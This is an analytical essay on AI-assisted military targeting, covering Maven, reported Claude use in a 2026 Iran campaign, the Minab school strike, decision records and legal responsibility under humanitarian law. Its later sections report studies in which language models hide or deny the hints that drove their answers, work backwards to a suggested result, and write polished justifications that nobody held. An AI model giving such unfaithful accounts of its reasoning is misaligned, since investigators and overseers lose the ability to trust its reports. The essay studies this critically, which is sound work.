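Israel has not published the software's logs, which could settle much of the dispute. They would presumably show how long each file stayed open, which intelligence the analyst consulted and how many names he rejected. Outsiders also cannot tell how many strikes began with a name from Lavender, so they cannot calculate how many civilians died because of its errors.

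### The Maven Smart System and Claude

In Iran, US forces had a more general tool, the Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. The system puts satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on one screen, where staff can go from detecting an object to assigning a weapon. US forces had already used Maven's computer vision to help find targets in Iraq and Syria in 2024.

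Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. She reported in 2024 that about 20 people could do targeting work that had occupied roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The goal indicates the pace the army wanted, not what happened over Iran.

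The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, announced that its forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that his staff used advanced AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

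Cooper's assurance covers who decides, but not how long the person had, whether anyone consulted a source outside the system, or how many recommendations staff rejected. These things cannot be inferred from the number of strikes either. Armed forces prepare many fixed targets months or years before a war, so an analyst may have studied a radar station for weeks even if a missile hit it in the busiest hour. But a file prepared that far in advance can go out of date, so somebody has to check it again before the attack.

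Claude, Anthropic's language model, is the other American system that reporters have linked to the campaign. Two days before the war, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that US defence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning. More specific claims come from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Washington Post reported that Claude worked inside Maven, and that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied coordinates.

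Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. These refusals did not cover decision support. Whatever Claude did in Iran, Anthropic's conditions relied on human review to make it acceptable, and the company had no publicly known way to check how good that review was.

### The missiles at Minab

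On the first morning of the war, US missiles reportedly hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reports more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone (2026) explains in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the building had once been inside the base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, at least nine years before the attack.

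The publicly available findings differ greatly in how firm they are.

| Claim | Status by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | A UN mission found reasonable grounds for this, and an initial US inquiry reportedly found it likely; Washington had not accepted responsibility |
| The missiles hit the building that US forces had aimed at | Found by the UN mission |
| US forces attacked a school on purpose | Denied by President Trump |
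| The target data were out of date | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Reported; no official finding published |
| Software selected the school | Not established |

The most detailed public findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which published its report on 17 September. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and video. It concluded that the damage to the school came neither from a stray missile nor from an attack on the base next door. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* adds that the mission based this conclusion partly on evidence that US forces had struck the school more than once.

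Amnesty International also found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the compound. This is consistent with a target list that still treated the school as part of the base, but it does not prove that such a list existed.

### What caused the mistake

In March, unnamed people briefed on the US military's investigation told The New York Times that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Middle East Eye. The Pentagon has not published the date of the data or the images that staff used. If the data described the building as part of the base, that description had been wrong since the wall went up.

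The UN mission gave a different reason, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It said the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission also criticised the failure to update the targeting intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military objective. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

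Both explanations could be true, since a report about a commander might have drawn planners' attention to a building that an old file already described as military. But they imply different failures. If planners thought they were attacking a naval building, they needed a recent picture of it. If they were pursuing a man, they also needed a second source for his location. And if they knew the building was a school and believed he was inside, they had to weigh the deaths of the children against the advantage of killing him.

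In the first case, the harm estimate would probably have been wrong as well. Planners who mistake a school for a naval building will count the people inside as enemy personnel, so the estimate can be too low however good the software is. They will also have no reason to delay the attack until the children have gone home.

The evidence that AI played a role is weaker. The Straits Times, citing a Bloomberg News investigation, reported that Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack. The Pentagon has not published the finding. Even if it is accurate, over-reliance describes how people behaved, and does not mean that a program malfunctioned, chose the school or recommended attacking it. No published official finding shows that Maven or Claude did any of these things.

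People made this kind of mistake long before they had such software, as in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. At Minab, software could have made the problem worse if officers treated the lack of a warning as clearance, or helped if it had compared the old target file with a new image. An investigator would have to see what the screen displayed and what the officers did next to find out which happened.

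### Was a better check feasible?

Whether the mistake was a violation depends on whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch thinks they plainly did not. Its Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the reported findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

The public facts support her on this point. The school was a fixed building, and the wall was visible in satellite images that a human rights organisation could obtain. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, so planners could have postponed this target or dropped it from the first day's list. The commander's reported presence might have made the attack seem urgent, but that would have been a reason to act quickly once someone had confirmed the location, and the Protocol's presumption for schools would still have applied in case of doubt.

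The United States has its own view of that presumption, but the duty to take feasible precautions would have called for an up-to-date image anyway. The mission called the school "clearly identifiable" as a civilian object.

Several checks may have failed. US forces keep no-strike lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals, but outsiders do not know whether the school in Minab was on one, when an analyst last looked at the building, whether a lawyer saw the file, or how long the approving officer had to decide. Published accounts of Minab and Gaza suggest that the right evidence never reached the people who approved the strikes. They do not show that a careful reviewer saw that evidence and was overruled.

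The mission found not only a failure of precautions but also reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because US forces knew of a substantial risk that they would hit a civilian object and acted recklessly. Truthout reports that the mission inferred recklessness partly from statements by President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm. Those statements may show the two leaders' attitude, but they are weak evidence of what the officers who handled this target knew.

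Another difficulty is that the mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack, a term that usually describes an attack not aimed at a specific military objective, yet found that US forces had aimed at this building. If officers sincerely but wrongly believed that the building was military, "indiscriminate" is an awkward description, and "failure to verify the target" is clearer. Specialists have also criticised the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls the analysis unconvincing, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

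### The unpublished investigation

The US military has interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, so its investigators can answer questions that the UN mission could not. In June, President Trump cited an investigation when he said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school, but the Pentagon had released no findings that would let anyone check his claim.

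Officials have been vaguer about Minab than about the second strike the mission examined, which killed or injured 22 civilians in the southern city of Lamerd on the same day. Central Command stated in March that it had launched no strikes into Lamerd that day, a clear denial that evidence could disprove. On Minab, officials have said that US operations comply with the law of armed conflict and that the investigation continues.

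The Straits Times reported in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, according to officials, and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Both claims come from unnamed sources. A Pentagon official said on the record that the investigation was ongoing and there were no updates. More than 70 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth on 8 October to demand answers about civilian casualties in Iran, including those at the school.

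Congress is considering whether to force the Pentagon to release the report. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit it to the committee within 30 days of completing the investigation, but the Pentagon decides when the investigation is complete. The committee would not necessarily publish the report.

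## How an explanation is produced after an attack

The officers who took part in the Minab strike can tell investigators what they remember, but they are unlikely to remember which version of a program was running, how old each picture on the screen was, or which option the software ranked second. Investigators can recover those details only if the armed forces stored them in a decision record at the time.

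### What a decision record contains

The warehouse strike shows why the record needs several parts. Suppose the families moved into the workshop on 7 May and the bomb fell at 2 a.m. on 9 May.

| Part of the record | Entry for the warehouse strike | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their dates | Last picture of the workshop, 5 May; online appeal for blankets for families there, collected 8 May, 7.40 p.m. | Whether the estimate relied on old data, and whether newer data had arrived |
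| Software version and settings | Version numbers, and the score needed for a nomination (0.7) | Whether the software would give the same output again |
| What the screen showed | "2 expected deaths", with no picture date and no mention of the appeal | What the commander could have learned from the system |
| Alternatives offered | Large bomb by day (14 deaths), small bomb at night (2 deaths) | Whether the software or the staff considered waiting for a new picture |
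| Changes and approvals | Analyst confirmed launch tubes, 5 May; commander approved, 8 May, 8.19 p.m. | Who could have stopped the attack, and what they knew |
| Time spent | Commander had the page open for four minutes | Whether the commander had time to look behind the summary |

The drone's picture of the empty workshop was accurate when it was taken but out of date by the evening of 8 May. By then the army's computers held an appeal for blankets that would have shown that families were there, but the commander never saw the appeal. An investigator who had only the list of inputs might conclude that the commander knew about the families and ignored them, while one who had only a record of the commander's screen might conclude that the army had no way of knowing about them. An investigator who had both would question the people who decided what the software should display.

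The army also has to keep the data as they were at the time of the attack. If the estimate program reads a population table that staff update every week, a rerun in June will use June's figures and may give a different estimate of deaths. Language models cause a similar problem, because a supplier may replace one version with another, and an army that rents access may no longer be able to run the old one.

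Even a good record is incomplete. The log shows that the commander had the page open for four minutes, but the commander may have spent three of them on the telephone. It also omits whatever the legal adviser said in person. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. A bare approval is also poor evidence that anyone exercised control. A commander's note of the expected harm and advantage would fill part of the gap, but officers may word such notes with a future inquiry in mind, so investigators would still need the automatic entries to check them.

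Public rules contain little that would help explain a particular attack. In November 2023 the United States and other countries adopted a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that the declaration calls for "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, but doesn't mention explainability. Its wording concerns how engineers build a model, so a state could apparently comply without storing anything about a particular strike. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls on states to require both explainability and traceability in all military AI systems.

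In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act in June 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, the bill would make the Pentagon keep records of decision-making and target selection for review after an engagement. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, so a separate program that nominates a warehouse as a target might fall outside it, as it may under Directive 3000.09. General rules on government records could apply more broadly. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives wants agencies to keep AI use and results as records when they rely on them to make decisions. That advice seems to cover a recommendation behind an air strike, although the story is mainly about President Trump's use of chatbots.

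### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. In the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, a missile destroyed a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision from Project Maven had helped identify the targets.

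The US military acknowledged the death in stages. In a quarterly report at the end of 2024, it accepted that two civilians had probably died. According to *Civilian Casualties*, a file by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, the report left unclear whether they died in Iraq or in a strike in Syria on the same day. In January 2025 the family received a two-line letter of condolence that didn't describe what had happened. That July, the Pentagon confirmed in a report that the strike had killed one man.

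Airwars and The Independent then asked whether AI had played a part. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports two answers from a Central Command spokesperson. One was that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The other was that Central Command had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

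The two answers are compatible if the strike file did not record where the nomination came from. An investigator could then read the whole file, find no sign of AI and still not know whether anyone had used it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, and none covered the technology used to choose the target. If the investigation into al-Rawi's death also left this out, "no indication" is weak evidence that the military did not use AI.

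The spokesperson also said there were no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). That assurance is hard to assess without knowing where the nomination came from. Analysts can follow the same steps to vet a colleague's report and a program's output, but the likely mistakes differ. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq, where al-Qaim lies. An investigator who knew that Maven had nominated the target would have had reason to ask about that weakness.

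Jessica Dorsey told The Independent that the second answer implies the military isn't keeping a record of its targeting assessments. That is the natural reading, but it may go too far, because the records might be in a system that the spokesperson's office could not search. However, the internal investigators should have been able to search that system, and the spokesperson called their investigation comprehensive.

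None of this shows that AI caused al-Rawi's death. He was a bystander, so whether a person or AI found the target, the mistake may have been in the harm estimate or the final check of the street. His family has no way to learn which. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, has since created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure stays attached to each target file, a future spokesperson should at least be able to say whether AI was involved.

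### A trace through explicit rules

A decision record is a list of entries and times. To explain why an attack went ahead, someone has to connect the entries, and how they can do that depends partly on the kind of software the army used.

The connection can be exact if the software follows written rules, as in the value model that divides a harm score by an advantage score. The investigator reruns the stored rules in order, using the stored scores and threshold, and writes down each result. In the warehouse case, suppose the small bomb had a harm score of 2, one unit for each expected death, and an advantage score of 10. The ratio was 0.20, below the threshold of 0.25, so the attack passed.

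The investigator can then calculate what level of harm would have reversed the verdict. With an advantage of 10, the attack would have failed the test at any harm above 2.5. Eleven deaths give a ratio of 1.1, more than four times the limit. The investigator can trace the harm score to one line in the estimate, "night occupancy of workshop: 0", and that line to the picture of 5 May.

The trace explains the calculation but not the figures that went into it, such as the advantage of 10. The commander may also have approved the strike without looking at the program's verdict, in which case even a perfect trace would explain a calculation that had no effect on the decision.

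### Feature attributions and counterfactuals

A trained program does not follow written rules, and Sullivan explains that a person who traced its millions of operations could not make sense of them. Researchers often change the inputs instead and see how the output changes. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the score, while a counterfactual identifies a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result.

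Suppose the program that nominated the warehouse used two kinds of evidence, lorries at night and radio intercepts, and nominated any building that scored at least 0.7. The investigator runs the stored version of the program four times.

| Evidence given to the program | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Radio only | 0.20 |
| Lorries only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The Shapley value, a common method of attribution, averages what each input adds over every order in which the program could receive the inputs. The lorries add 0.50 if they come first (from 0.10 to 0.60) and 0.70 if they come after the radio intercepts (from 0.20 to 0.90), so their average is 0.60. The radio intercepts add 0.10 if they come first and 0.30 if they come second, an average of 0.20. The two averages sum to 0.80, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

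The lorries therefore get three times as much credit as the radio intercepts, but the program needed both to nominate the warehouse. Without the intercepts, the score would have been 0.60, which was too low for a nomination. An investigator who looked only at the credit might dismiss them as a detail. The credit also depends on the method used to calculate it. Removing one input at a time from the full set gives 0.70 to the lorries and 0.30 to the radio, which adds up to more than the rise in the score. An explanation that lists "lorries: 0.60" should therefore name the method used.

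Real systems may have hundreds of inputs, many of them related. If the investigator deletes the lorries but leaves the tyre tracks they made, the program receives a scene unlike anything in its training data, and its score may mean little. Even an accurate attribution cannot show whether the lorries carried rockets or vegetables.

The main difficulty in explaining the warehouse strike is that the nomination was correct. The analyst found launch tubes on the loading dock. The eleven deaths resulted from the harm estimate, so the investigator could explain the nomination fully without learning why those people died.

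Sullivan thinks an opaque program's proportionality assessment would be impossible to check in real time and "only marginally easier after-the-fact". This seems right about the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, but less convincing about the inputs. An investigator with a stored copy of the program can find out which inputs affected the score without understanding how the network works.

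### Text from a language model

A language model can turn a strike file into a readable account in seconds. It takes a prompt, which may include the file and a question, and generates an answer piece by piece. This procedure does not require any sentence in the answer to match an entry in the record.

Armies could use a language model's text as an explanation in two situations. If the model recommended the strike, it may have first written out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, which the army can store. Staff may also ask a model afterwards to explain a decision that people or other software made. That model had no part in the decision, so it has no reasoning of its own to report and can only summarise the file or fill its gaps.

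For the warehouse, the model might write that planners chose a small weapon at night "on the basis of recent imagery" and expected two deaths, which were not excessive. Most of that matches the record, but the picture of the workshop was four days old, and nobody on the staff had considered whether that was recent enough. The case depends on that question, and a reader without the record would probably accept the word "recent".

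### The commander's own reasons

If no software weighed the two expected deaths against an end to most of the rocket fire, only the commander can explain that judgment. An investigator obtains the commander's reasons from notes, a written statement or an interview. In this case the commander might say, "I understood that the workshop was empty at night, and the road had to reopen." The investigator can check the claim about the workshop against the stored copy of the screen.

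Memory of a strike may change after news of the deaths it caused, and a commander facing an inquiry has an interest in remembering a careful decision. An honest explanation can also rest on misread evidence. In August 2021 a US drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker in Kabul, and nine members of his family. Ahmadi had been loading water into his car, but according to Airwars, an official told the military inquiry that he had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", and that this was a factor in the decision to strike. Officers also took the large explosions after the strike as support for their belief that the car was dangerous. In Pentagon files on civilian casualties, The New York Times found repeated signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for an existing belief.

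The Kabul officials may well have given a faithful explanation, since they did fire because of how a man loaded his car. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still contain a false belief about the target. An investigator has to check whether the commander held the belief and whether the evidence supported it.

Reasons are also useful before the attack. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes reason-giving in law as a way to influence and restrain the human who decides, and argues that explanations from a machine largely fail to improve decisions in this way. Reasons that a commander writes after the attack also come too late to improve the decision. If the commander had instead written "the workshop is empty" on the evening of 8 May, the legal adviser could have asked when anyone had last looked.

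### Four explanations of the warehouse strike

| Source of the explanation | What the investigator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | The attack passed at 0.20 and would have failed at any harm above 2.5 | Why the advantage was worth 10, and whether the verdict influenced the commander |
| Attribution and counterfactual | The nomination needed both the lorries and the radio intercepts | Why the estimate treated the workshop as empty |
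| Language-model text | A summary of the file, with one unsupported word | Whether anyone held the reasons in it |
| Commander's statement | The commander believed that the workshop was empty | Why that belief was out of date |

Explaining the deaths takes more than one row. The rule trace leads to the zero for the workshop, the commander's statement shows that the zero mattered, and the record shows that the appeal for blankets was already in the system. If the warehouse had held vegetables, the attribution would have been the most useful of the four, because the fault would have started with the nomination.

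*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) proposes combining explanations in layers. The lowest layer ties the explanation to the model's internal states, so that it isn't entirely made up afterwards. The middle layer links inputs to outputs in terms a person can follow, and the top layer refers to policy. The layers form one package, from which an operator, an auditor or a person affected by the decision can each take what they need.

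Layered explanations would suit armies that have to keep intelligence secret. A family could receive the top layer while an investigator with security clearance checks it against the layers below. The al-Rawi family's letter had almost no top layer, and the spokesperson's answers suggest that the lower layers were missing or inaccessible. By contrast, text that a language model writes after the event has a polished top layer but may have nothing underneath.

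### How often models leave out what drove the answer

To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what caused its answer, researchers add a known influence and check whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. The models usually chose that answer and gave reasons for it, although they would often have chosen another one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

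In one example, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. Its written solution looked like an ordinary calculation. A military equivalent would be a harm estimate in which the model adjusts the assumed number of people at home until the total falls below a limit the user mentioned.

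Investigators cannot rely on asking the model what influenced its decision. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably influenced their answers. Models also sometimes make a mistake in their written reasoning, correct it internally and reach the right answer without mentioning the correction. An investigator might then blame the mistake for a decision it did not affect.

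*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews the evidence up to September, reports that reasoning models mention the hints they rely on less than 20% of the time. This figure may differ from 25% and 39% because the kinds of hint differed, and some are easier to admit than others. The review also says that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are more faithful than other models but "far from perfect".

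If explanations mention a remark that determined the recommendation only 25% of the time, an explanation that mentions none offers almost no reassurance. Suppose that in 20 of 100 strike files, a superior's remark about the importance of the target determined the model's recommendation. The explanation mentions the remark in five of those files and omits it in 15. None of the other 80 explanations mentions such a remark. The investigator therefore has 95 explanations with no sign of pressure, and in 15 of those cases, or about 16%, a remark determined the recommendation. Reading such an explanation lowers the estimated chance of this only from 20% to 16%.

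These rates may not apply to targeting, because the hints were planted in questions with known answers and the two named models date from early 2025, several generations ago. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative despite being unfaithful in this sense. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise links the influence of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A model may need the written steps to solve a hard problem, whereas it can use a simple hint without writing anything down.

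A strike file could contain both kinds of influence. A model may need written steps to combine six reports about a building, so its text would probably reveal how it did so. But it can act on a line such as "the general wants this one tonight" without any reasoning, as it can with a hint. Investigators would most want to know about that line, and the experiments suggest that models are especially likely to leave it out of their explanations.

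### A justification that nobody held

The greater danger may come after the attack, when staff have to answer an inquiry and a language model can write the answer. If an officer asks the model to explain why the strike was lawful, the request already contains the conclusion. The model has learned from its training text how lawyers write about proportionality, so it can supply the usual elements whether or not anyone considered them before the strike. The officer may not intend to deceive anyone and may just think the draft sounds right.

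In the warehouse case, the draft might add that the commander "considered the possible presence of displaced persons and judged further surveillance impracticable". This reason would be good but false, because nobody had thought about displaced people and a drone was free that evening. Once the commander reads and signs the statement, it becomes the commander's own account, and by the time of an interview the commander may even remember the decision that way.

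Sullivan notes that under IHL the legality of an action often depends on whether the explanation given for it is true. A convincing false justification therefore does more harm than a vague letter, because it may satisfy investigators who would have questioned a vague one further.

Before language models, an officer who invented a justification for an attack had to know the law and the file well enough to make it fit, and knew that it was invented. With a model, an officer can produce a false justification without that knowledge and without realizing it is false, and can produce many more with little extra effort.

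An army can reduce the risk by requiring every sentence about what someone knew, considered or decided to cite an entry timestamped before the attack. The sentence about displaced people has no such entry, so the investigator would delete it or put it to the commander as a question. Staff should also keep the prompt, because "list every entry about the workshop" is likely to produce a different answer from "explain why the attack was lawful". The commander should give an account before reading any draft, for the same reason that a reviewer should judge a target before seeing the system's answer.

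### Replaying the record

An investigator can test an explanation of a program's output by running the program again. The investigator first loads the stored version with the stored inputs and checks that the output matches the original. If a rule-based program gave 0.20 on 8 May and gives 0.31 now, something is missing from the record, perhaps an updated table. Any explanation that relies on the rerun is unreliable until the investigator finds out what changed.

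Language models often give different answers to the same prompt because they generate words partly at random. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence, and the investigator has to run the prompt many times and compare how often each answer appears.

The next step is to change one input. *Position* (2026) describes this test for written reasoning. Researchers change the factor in the prompt that the model called decisive, then check whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. Suppose a language model recommended the warehouse strike and wrote that the empty workshop was decisive. The file also contained a line from the operations staff saying the road had to be open by morning, which the model's reasoning didn't mention. The investigator runs each version of the prompt 100 times.

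| Version of the file | Runs in which the model recommends the strike |
|---|---|
| As stored | 92 |
| Eleven people in the workshop | 90 |
| Line about the road removed | 41 |

The gap between 92 and 90 could easily be chance, unlike the gap between 92 and 41. The model's explanation was unfaithful because the empty workshop, which it cited as decisive, made almost no difference, while the line it left out accounted for about half of the recommendations. Worse, the test showed that the model would usually have recommended the strike even with eleven people in the file.

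*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three properties. Written reasoning is sufficient if it helps to determine the answer, necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer once the reasoning is known. The reasoning in this example is incomplete because the line about the road affected the answer without going through it. The paper measures these properties partly by blocking connections inside the model. An army that only rents access to a commercial model may be unable to do that, but it can still delete a line from the file and check whether the answer changes.

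Changing one input at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. If two lines in the file had mentioned the road, removing either one alone might have changed nothing, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the road didn't matter. Removing related inputs together solves this, but it takes more runs and requires someone who knows the file well enough to recognise which ones are related.

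An investigator can't retest the commander's decision under the same conditions, because the commander now knows that eleven people died. The investigator can, however, show the stored page to other officers who haven't heard about the strike and ask what they would want to know before approving it. If most of them never ask when a drone last photographed the workshop, the page's design needs correcting. The best evidence of what the commander was thinking during those four minutes would be a note written before 8.19 p.m., since the other officers' answers can't prove it.

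## What an explanation can show about legality and responsibility

After replaying the record and interviewing the commander, an investigator has two accounts of the warehouse strike. One traces what led the software to nominate the warehouse and to count two people next door, and the other describes what the commander believed. The investigator then has to apply the law to both. An explanation of the software helps with some legal questions much more than with others.

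| Legal question | What an explanation of the software can show | What the investigator must learn elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Was the warehouse a military objective? | Lorries and radio intercepts led to the nomination | Whether the building held rockets |
| Did the staff take all feasible precautions? | The estimate used a picture from 5 May | Whether a drone was free, and who could have sent it |
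| How much harm should they have expected? | Why the screen showed two deaths | What other information the staff had or could have obtained |
| Was the expected harm excessive? | The scores and threshold, if the software weighed harm against advantage | Whether a reasonable commander could have reached the same judgement |
| Who is responsible? | Which settings someone chose, and when | What each person knew, intended and had the power to change |

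### The Hostage case

An investigator must judge the strike on the information available at the time. The best-known precedent for this rule is the Hostage case, in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried a group of German generals between July 1947 and February 1948. Most of the charges concerned the killing of hostages and other civilians in the Balkans, but one concerned Lothar Rendulic's devastation of Finnmark, in northern Norway, as his army retreated in late 1944.

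*The Hostages Trial*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the case, describes the situation Rendulic faced. Finland had made peace with the Soviet Union and given German troops fourteen days to leave. Soviet forces attacked his army as it withdrew, and in October Germany recalled his four best mountain divisions, which cut his strength by about half. He knew the enemy could pursue him by land or put troops ashore behind him, but extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. He removed the population and destroyed houses, bridges, roads and ports. Soviet forces did not pursue him as far as he had expected.

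The judges accepted that the destruction could well be considered unnecessary in hindsight. They convicted Rendulic on other charges but acquitted him of this one, because they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They found that he could honestly have concluded from the conditions he saw that military necessity demanded the destruction, and that an honest error of judgement was not a crime. *Honest Errors?* (Swedish Defence University, 2021) says the ruling laid the foundation for the "Rendulic Rule", now a key principle of customary IHL.

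The rule limits how an investigator may use an explanation of the software. If tests in June reveal that the estimate program regularly undercounts people in workshops, that helps to explain the eleven deaths, but it counts against the commander only if the commander knew of the fault in May or could reasonably have learned of it. The limit also applies to discoveries that favour the commander. If analysts decode an intercept in June and learn that the warehouse held twice as many rockets as anyone had thought, the commander cannot add the extra rockets to the advantage anticipated in May.

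The same judgment also supports a duty to seek out information. The tribunal held that a general in charge of occupied territory who fails to obtain complete information "is in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence", and that he must ask for further reports if the ones he has are plainly inadequate. The judges were discussing reports of reprisal killings, so the ruling applies to a target file only by analogy, but the analogy fits the warehouse case. The commander's page predicted two deaths without dating the picture behind the figure, and a careful reader could have noticed the missing date and asked about it.

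The Finnmark ruling also shows how much a verdict can depend on evidence of what a commander knew. *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, a chapter in a recent book on the case, argues that the tribunal did not consider all the available information. The acquittal shocked Norwegians because 500 days earlier another tribunal at Nuremberg had convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts. If a court has no dated record of what a commander saw, it has to rely heavily on the commander's own account.

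### The state, the attacker and the superior

The judges in the Hostage case said they did not have to decide whether the destruction of Finnmark had actually been necessary. They were deciding whether one man had committed a crime, and his innocence would not have settled whether Germany had broken the law. An investigator likewise has to keep state and individual responsibility separate, because each needs different proof.

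A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and Article 91 of the Protocol makes it liable to pay compensation for violations. A claimant has to show that members of those forces carried out the attack and that it broke a rule, which the deaths alone do not prove. The claimant need not name a guilty officer or prove that anyone meant to break the law.

The whole army's knowledge matters here. The appeal for blankets reached its computers 39 minutes before the commander approved the strike. The commander may be blameless for not seeing it, while the state may be responsible for fielding software that left it off the page. The state could reply that no army can read everything it collects within 39 minutes. An investigator would then ask how hard it would have been to match new messages to targets awaiting approval, and an explanation of the software would help answer that.

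An individual can be tried only for a crime. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause incidental harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage anticipated. The Protocol's proportionality rule contains neither "clearly" nor "overall". If the staff had expected 20 deaths at the warehouse, some competent officers might have judged that excessive and others might not. The attack might then have broken the Protocol without being a crime under the Statute.

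The mental element is just as demanding. Article 30 of the Statute defines knowledge of a consequence as awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who sincerely believed that the workshop was empty did not know that families would die there, even if the belief was careless. The UN mission's finding that US forces acted recklessly at Minab would probably fall short of this standard, although the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. (Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Statute.)

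Delegating a decision to software can make a conviction harder. According to a note in the ICC's Elements of Crimes, which guides its judges, the accused must personally have made the value judgement that the harm was clearly excessive. A commander who left the weighing to decision-support software could therefore argue that they never made that judgement. A court might still infer it from the figures on the screen, particularly if they were extreme.

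Superiors can also be responsible for what their subordinates do. Article 87 of the Protocol obliges commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86(2), superiors are responsible if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures. Article 28 of the Rome Statute similarly covers military commanders who "should have known" of crimes by forces under their effective control.

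Both rules require wrongdoing by a subordinate, and software is not a subordinate. If the analyst made an honest mistake about the workshop, there is no crime for which a general could answer under Article 28. The Protocol is broader because it also covers breaches that are not crimes and allows disciplinary action as well as prosecution.

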